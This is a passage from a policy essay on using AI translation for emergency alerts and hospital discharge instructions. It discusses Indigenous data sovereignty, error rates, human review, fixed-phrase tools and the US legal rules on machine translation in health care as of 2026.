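The Yup'ik translators whom Prisma contacted doubted that AI could handle their language. Julia Jimmie, who had helped expose the 2022 documents, said a translator has to know what they are talking about to put a Yup'ik word together. Their doubts are reasonable, since models have little Yup'ik text to learn from, but none of the translators had tested a current model.

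They also had reason to ask what would happen to their work. In the Weather Service's system, every correction a forecaster makes trains the AI. If a disaster contractor's tool worked the same way, a few Yup'ik translators could end up teaching a company's model their language while filling in aid forms. The company could then sell the model or use it to replace the translators.

Data sovereignty is a tribal nation's right to decide how others collect and use its data, including recordings and translations of its language. Morgan Gray, a Chickasaw policy analyst at Arizona State University, argues that a tribe needs full information about how an AI system will use its data, time to consider the consequences, and the right to refuse. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples also calls for free, prior and informed consent before others use Indigenous cultural knowledge.

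These worries have a recent precedent. Lakota elders spent years sharing their knowledge with a nonprofit that had promised to help preserve their language. The nonprofit copyrighted the material and tried to sell it back to tribe members in textbooks. In 2022, the Standing Rock Sioux Tribal Council voted to banish the nonprofit.

If a tribe refuses to share its data, AI in its language will arrive later or not at all, and some of its members may go without help that they would have accepted. That harm is real, but the people it affects also choose the tribe's government. They don't choose the companies or federal agencies that decide to leave a language out. Tribes may also want AI on their own terms. A Choctaw computer scientist has built a chatbot that converses in Choctaw, and an Anishinaabe roboticist has designed a robot that helps children learn Anishinaabemowin.

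An emergency leaves little time to negotiate how translators' work may be used. FEMA could agree with tribes beforehand on contract terms that let the work be used to help disaster survivors but forbid anyone to train a model on it without the tribe's separate consent.

### Which approach fits which warning

| | Weather Service's AI | FCC's templates |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a minute without human review, several minutes with it | Almost immediate, but phone companies have until June 2028 |
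| Reach | People who find a separate website, mostly in areas whose forecast office takes part | Supported phones in the danger area, if the sender uses a template and the owner has set the language |
| Errors | Each new sentence can contain a new error | Reviewers have checked most of the wording, but any mistake they missed will recur in every alert |
| Who is left with English | Speakers of other languages, and people whose local office doesn't take part | Speakers of languages outside the list, and everyone when an alert has no template |

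An earthquake alert may give people ten seconds to take cover. A translation that takes even a minute would arrive after the shaking, so only a message already translated and stored on the phone can help. Google's earthquake alerts on Android already display stored text when a network of sensors sends a signal.

People have days of notice before a hurricane, but the details they need, such as where it will land and which areas are in danger, change every few hours. Translating these details is worth a delay of a minute or even an hour. AI suits this job, especially when a forecaster can check the translation before it goes out.

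Templates and AI translation would work better together. A Vietnamese speaker could receive a template message to leave now, with a link to an AI translation of the local evacuation order, including the shelter's address and the closed roads. If the AI got a detail wrong, the instruction to leave would still be right. The link would have to open directly in Vietnamese, and someone would have to check the shelter's address first.

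For Somali, the obvious first step is to pay professionals to translate the 18 templates, which are only a few pages long. Local translators and a second reader could do the same for Yugtun and Iñupiaq if the tribes agree. Because both languages are mainly oral, recordings may reach more people than text. Villages could have the recordings ready before the next typhoon, without waiting for an AI that can speak either language.

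## Adding human review, fixed phrases and warnings in clinical care

A hospital has several options between handing over an unchecked AI translation and refusing to translate. A translator can correct the AI's draft before the patient's family gets it, or check it afterwards. Professionals can translate common text in advance. Staff can attach a warning and the English original, or the tool can pass the request to a person.

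US health rules require a qualified translator to review the machine translation of most discharge pages, so a warning alone isn't enough. The review protects families when a translator is available, but requiring it can leave families with only the English page if their language has no qualified translator.

### Correcting the draft first

A translator who reads the English and the Somali side by side can fix a wrong dose before it reaches anyone. How much this review helps depends on the quality of the draft translation.

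If a reviewer found and fixed 90% of the flawed sections in the Seattle hospital's AI-translated documents, the share of Spanish documents with a clinically impactful error would fall from 24% to about 3%. About a third of the Somali documents would still have one, because the flawed documents averaged four bad sections each and the reviewer would have to catch them all. Professionals who translated the Somali documents from scratch had a similar rate, 32%. The reviewer would also have to correct nearly every Somali section, so the AI would save little work.

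The 90% is a guess, and reviewers may do worse with fluent drafts that don't seem to need attention. A hospital can measure how well its reviewers do by adding a few known errors to test pages and counting how many they find.

An AI draft may also shorten the wait less than managers expect. At a typical pace of 2,000 to 2,500 words a day, a professional needs about an hour to translate a 243-word page, the median length in Seattle. If the page takes several days to come back, it spends most of that time waiting in a queue. A faster first draft helps only if a reviewer is on call to read it.

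Even a nurse who grew up speaking Somali may not qualify as a reviewer. According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, a qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, be able to translate accurately and impartially with the necessary specialized vocabulary, and follow translators' ethics, including confidentiality. Employees don't qualify just by saying they speak the language. A hospital could test its bilingual staff and pay those who pass to review pages, so that it would have reviewers when no agency is available.

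### Checking the page afterwards

If nobody can review the page tonight, the nurse could give it to the family and have a translator check it in the morning. This gets the family help immediately, but they may act on an error before the translator catches it.

Suppose the page gives the wrong dose of a medicine that the child takes every six hours. If the parent gives the first dose at 2 a.m. and a translator finds the mistake at 10 a.m., the child will have had two wrong doses. If the family goes home at 10 p.m. on Friday and the translator starts work at 10 a.m. on Monday, the child will have had ten wrong doses by then.

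After the translator finds an error, someone still has to reach the parent, explain the correction in Somali and make sure the family throws the old page away. Before the family leaves, the nurse should write down a working phone number and save the exact text the AI produced. Without the saved text, the translator might run the English through the tool again, get a slightly different translation and approve a page the family never saw.

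Spoken translation also needs a record. If an ambulance crew questions a patient through a phone app that keeps no transcript, a translator can't check the translation the next day.

### Translating common text in advance

Professionals can avoid the night-time problem by translating a hospital's common text in advance, as they did for the alerts stored on phones. The Seattle study suggests this could cover many discharge instructions, because 27 of its 34 sets were template text. If a hospital had 200 templates of 243 words each, one translator could translate them all into Somali in about a month. A second reader could check them without keeping a family waiting, and the nurse could print the right one in seconds.

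Text that changes from patient to patient remains difficult. A template with a blank for the number of tablets can produce errors in Arabic, which uses different word forms for one, two and three tablets. Translators should therefore approve whole sentences with each number already in place. Software that assembles an instruction from pieces can change its meaning, as in the pharmacy labels where the English "once" appeared in Spanish text and became eleven.

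The chance that approved translations cover a whole page falls quickly as the page gets longer. If a hospital has approved translations for 95% of the sentences its doctors use, and the gaps occur at random, a 20-sentence page has a 36% chance of being fully covered (0.95²⁰). The tool should show the nurse which sentences have no approved translation, so that an interpreter can translate them by phone. Leaving them out without warning would create the kind of omission that parents find hardest to notice.

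A conversation is harder to prepare for than a written document. BabelDr, a tool developed by Geneva University Hospitals and the University of Geneva, lets a doctor ask a question aloud in French, in their own words. The system finds the closest question in its list of professionally translated sentences and shows it to the doctor in French. If the doctor approves it, the patient hears the stored translation. The software can pick the wrong question, but the doctor can catch that mistake without knowing the patient's language, a check that ordinary machine translation doesn't provide.

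In *A Speech-Enabled Fixed-Phrase Translator for Emergency Settings* (Spechbach, Gerlach and colleagues, 2019), 12 doctors used BabelDr to question two Arabic speakers acting as patients, one with a urinary infection and one with pain from a kidney stone. All 12 doctors reached the right diagnosis in both cases. But half felt constrained by the tool, and some thought they couldn't ask enough questions.

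The actors played patients with common conditions and were told to answer "no" or vaguely about any symptom that wasn't on their list. A real patient might volunteer something important that no stored question asks about, and a tool that translates only the doctor's side would miss it. BabelDr's developers also compared it with Google Translate in 2017 and found their own tool more reliable, but Google's system has changed so much since then that the comparison is of little use for choosing between them in 2026. BabelDr's remaining advantage is that a person has already checked every sentence the patient hears.

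### Attaching the English and a warning

Attaching the English original takes almost no effort. The parent may not be able to read it, but a pharmacist or a doctor at another hospital can use it to see what the page was meant to contain. It works best if the lines are numbered the same way in both versions, so that the parent can point to the line they are asking about.

A warning should include an interpreter's phone number. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) explain in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* that American hospitals must include a notice with discharge papers saying that language help is available, in English and at least the 15 languages most common among people with limited English in the state. A hospital could print the interpreter's direct number beside each language on that notice. Patients who speak other languages may not be able to read it, so the hospital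 should add any others that its own patients speak.

A warning becomes harmful if staff rely on it instead of correcting the translation. The Seattle hospital's Somali translations would have been just as dangerous with a disclaimer.

### Passing the request to a person

An AI tool that can't translate safely can still connect the nurse to an interpreter. An interpreter helps more than a translated page because the parent can ask questions and the interpreter can notice confusion. But if the family gives up before anyone answers, the effect is the same as refusing to help, so the hospital should set a time limit after which the nurse moves to the next option.

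Interpreters are expensive, and according to Youdelman and de Kervor, Medicare and most private insurers don't pay for them. Eighteen states reimburse providers under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. But going without interpreters costs money too. A 2017 study they cite linked easier access to interpreters during hospital stays with fewer readmissions, and estimated a net saving of $161,404 a month per hospital. They also cite 35 malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 in which language barriers played a large part. These cost over $5 million in damages, settlements and legal fees, or roughly $140,000 each. In 32 of them, the providers hadn't used a competent interpreter.

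An AI that answers medical questions, rather than translating a page, may need to pass some of them to a clinician. Two Indian chatbots, both on WhatsApp, do this in different ways. Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2025) describe the first in *ASHABot*. It serves community health workers. When it can't answer a question from its approved material, it sends the question to the nurses who supervise the workers. In interviews, health workers said they could ask the chatbot basic or sensitive questions that they hesitated to ask a supervisor. The supervisors learned from answering the questions sent to them but worried about the extra work and being held accountable for their answers.

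CataractBot, which many of the same researchers built for patients having eye surgery, answers immediately, then sends the answer to a doctor to verify. In a trial with 49 patients and relatives, four doctors and two patient coordinators, users said they trusted CataractBot because doctors verified its answers.

The two designs suit different risks. CataractBot's patients can act on a wrong answer before the doctor sees it. This matters little if they asked when they can wash their hair, but a lot if they asked about sudden eye pain. ASHABot's health workers have to wait for answers to hard questions, but the chatbot doesn't guess in the meantime. ASHABot still has to detect which questions it can't answer, and automatic signals of this are unreliable in less-resourced languages.

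Neither design automatically solves the translation problem. If a doctor checks the medical advice in English but the patient reads it in Kannada, a safe system also needs someone to check the Kannada version.

### Matching the safeguard to the message

Kokorelias and colleagues propose sorting messages into three levels of risk:

| Risk | Examples | Use of AI | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
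| Low | Scheduling, administrative notices | With basic checks | Confirm the language and that the text is understandable |
| Moderate | Routine discharge instructions, standard education material | If a clinician or other staff member verifies the translation | Have the patient explain the instructions back; record the tool and language; use a bilingual checker if feasible |
| High | Consent, complex diagnoses, mental health, end-of-life care | Only to support documentation or review | A professional interpreter; stop and defer to the interpreter if understanding is uncertain |

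The high-risk row is sound, especially the rule to stop when the patient may not have understood. The moderate row is too lenient for Somali because it makes a bilingual checker optional, and a clinician who can't read Somali can't verify a Somali page. Having the parent explain the instructions back is a good test, but if the same AI translates the reply, it may repeat or hide the original mistake, so an interpreter has to be on the line for that conversation.

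Discharge instructions are also hard to classify. Kokorelias and colleagues rate them as moderate risk in this framework but low risk in their conclusion. One page can mix safe and dangerous instructions, so it makes more sense to classify each sentence by risk than the whole document. Risk levels should also depend on the language. The framework partly allows for this, because Kokorelias and colleagues say elsewhere that a health system should first validate the AI's accuracy locally.

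### When US rules require a translator

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, which includes nearly every American hospital. The regulation on machine translation, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), requires a qualified human translator to review the output if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

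A page with a child's medicine dose meets at least the second condition, but a note about where to park probably meets none. According to Nguyen (2026), in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, the health department, HHS, declined a request during the 2024 rulemaking to go further and require human review of every machine translation. It also chose not to require hospitals to tell patients when they use machine translation.

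The duty to review applies however well the system works, so a hospital whose AI makes almost no errors in Spanish has the same obligation as one whose AI writes nonsense in Somali. This makes the rule easy to follow and enforce, but it forces hospitals to spend translators' time on good Spanish drafts when they could spend it on Somali ones.

The regulation has an emergency exception for untrained human interpreters but not for machine translation. When an emergency threatens someone's safety, staff may rely on an untrained adult, or even a child, while they look for a qualified interpreter, as long as the qualified interpreter then confirms or adds to what was said. The HHS Office for Civil Rights applied similar reasoning to machine translation in its December 2024 letter, which gives the example of an emergency medical technician who may use it first if a qualified translator checks the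 translation as soon as practicable.

The letter explains how the department reads the law and doesn't bind the public, so it is a weaker legal basis than the regulation. It also applies only when review isn't feasible until the emergency has passed. A hospital that discharges Somali-speaking families every night and never arranges a reviewer would struggle to show that it faces an emergency each night.

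For a discharge page that includes a dose, the rules probably work out like this:

| Response | Position under the federal rules |
|---|---|
| A qualified translator corrects the draft first | Allowed |
| A translator checks it later | Defensible in an emergency, under the letter |
| Staff print a template that a qualified translator has translated | Allowed, since nobody relies on machine translation |
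| Staff attach a warning but nobody reviews the page | Not allowed |
| A qualified interpreter reads the English page aloud | Allowed for spoken help, though the family may also need a written version |
| The family gets only the English page | A likely violation unless the hospital took other reasonable steps |

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The review requirement stayed in place through two years of changes to federal language policy. In March 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14224 made English the official language and revoked a 2000 order on language access. In July, the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025) announced that the department was withdrawing its guidance to organizations that receive federal funds. It also told agencies to consider English-only services where the law allows.

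Both documents apply only to federal agencies, and a hospital that receives federal funds keeps its own obligations to patients, as the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out. Practical support has shrunk, though. The December 2024 letter suggests lep.gov for finding a state's most common languages, but the Justice Department suspended that site in July 2025, according to its page *Limited English Proficiency* (2025). The Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own language guidance a year later, as AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026) reports.

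In October 2025, a federal court also struck down part of the Section 1557 regulation in a ruling on gender identity. HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the other provisions remain in force, and the official text still contained the review requirement on July 20, 2026.

The December 2024 letter's status is less secure. HHS's *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192*, from January 2026, withdrew or disavowed several of the office's documents. In May, Nguyen, a health care lawyer, still described the letter as part of the federal framework. A hospital should check the list of withdrawn documents before it writes the emergency exception into its policy. If the letter is withdrawn, the duty to review will remain, but ambulance crews will lose the clearest official statement that they may translate first and check later.

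### California and England

California's AB 3030 requires AI-generated messages to patients about their clinical information to carry a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person. Messages reviewed by a licensed or certified health care provider are exempt, but that provider need not be a translator. An English-speaking doctor could approve the English text, have an AI translate it into Somali, and believe that no disclaimer was needed. The federal rule would still require a qualified translator for the Somali.

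Another California bill, AB 1242, would close that gap by excluding AI without human review from the legal definitions of "qualified interpreter", "qualified translator" and "translation". Nguyen reported in May 2026 that it was pending in the state Senate, so California hospitals need to check whether it has become law. Texas requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in services or treatment, but this rule doesn't require anyone to check the AI's output.

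NHS England's 2018 guidance on interpreting and translation in primary care advises doctors' offices to avoid automated online tools such as Google Translate because nobody can assure their quality. That was sensible in 2018, when doctors had no way to know whether a given translation was safe. But the guidance doesn't distinguish between languages, or between translating a dose and translating an appointment time, and it leaves doctors with no alternative when no interpreter is available.

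### Whether refusing one language is discrimination

If the hospital turns off AI translation in Somali but keeps it in Spanish, whether this breaks the law depends mostly on what Somali speakers get instead.

The Section 1557 regulation requires reasonable steps to give each person with limited English meaningful access, through qualified interpreters and translators when language services are needed. It does not entitle anyone to AI. A hospital that withholds a bad Somali translation and provides an interpreter has met that duty, and arguably serves Somali speakers better than Spanish speakers. If it hands over the English page instead of providing an interpreter, it may have violated the regulation, whatever its motives. HHS gives substantial weight to the importance of the communication, according to eCFR, and instructions for looking after a sick child at home are among the most important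 documents a hospital provides. HHS can also consider how effective the hospital's written language procedures are.

Title VI offered a second route until July 2026, when HHS abolished its rule on disparate impact. The department now enforces only the ban on intentional discrimination by race, color or national origin, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. Private citizens have been unable to sue over unequal effects under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) concludes that people with such claims now have effectively no recourse under that law.

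Proving intent would be difficult. The Department of Justice argues that language is not the same as national origin, and that a language rule counts as a stand-in for national origin only if nothing else can explain it. It cites a California case in which Hmong-speaking crime victims didn't get police interpreters. The court found no unconstitutional discrimination, but said that if a government targeted one language group, people might infer that it was targeting the ethnic group. In a footnote to its memo, the department acknowledges that some courts have seen a closer connection between language and national origin.

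Under that test, a verification record protects the hospital as well as its patients. A hospital has a good explanation for turning Somali off if its record shows that 33 of 34 Somali pages had serious errors. Its explanation would be much weaker if it had never tested any language and turned off only Somali, particularly if its Vietnamese pages were just as bad.

The change to Title VI may also weaken the duty to provide language help outside health care. HHS's *Summary of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients Regarding Title VI* based the duty to take reasonable steps on 45 CFR 80.3(b)(2), the provision on policies with discriminatory effects, which HHS has now removed. Hospitals still have a separate duty under the Section 1557 regulation, and LeadingAge notes that the July change affects only Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from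 Title VI, so a hospital could argue that Section 1557 should also cover only intentional discrimination. Courts might reject that argument, but the change makes the duty more vulnerable to it.

### When no qualified translator exists

In a language with no qualified translator, the requirement to review machine translation becomes a ban on using it for anything important. The hospital can't lawfully hand over an unreviewed translation, so the family gets the English text. Allowing the hospital to check the translation "as soon as practicable" doesn't help if a qualified translator never becomes available.

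Whether the ban helps families depends on how often the system is wrong. If the threshold formula gives a limit of 50%, for example, the ban protects families from a system that gets 97% of pages wrong, but deprives them of a useful page when the system gets only 24% wrong.

Hospitals will often have more options than they think. Translators can review text remotely, so a hospital without a Somali translator may find one in another state. The rules also allow relay interpreting, which uses two interpreters in sequence. If nobody speaks both English and Mam, a Mayan language of Guatemala, one interpreter can go from English to Spanish and a second from Spanish to Mam. Relay takes longer and errors can enter at either step, but both interpreters can ask what the doctor meant. It also suits mainly spoken languages, which may have qualified interpreters but no qualified translators of written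 text.

For some languages, hospitals will still be unable to find a translator. HHS could write a narrow exception that lets a hospital use an unreviewed translation after a documented search has failed, provided the system has passed a published test in that language. The hospital would have to attach the English text and a warning in the family's language, and keep looking for someone to check the translation. The main danger is that hospitals would stop searching, because using the exception is cheaper than hiring an interpreter. HHS could limit this by requiring hospitals to report how often they use the exception in each language. If a Seattle hospital reported every week that it couldn't find a Somali translator, for example, HHS would know that it wasn't making a serious effort to find one.
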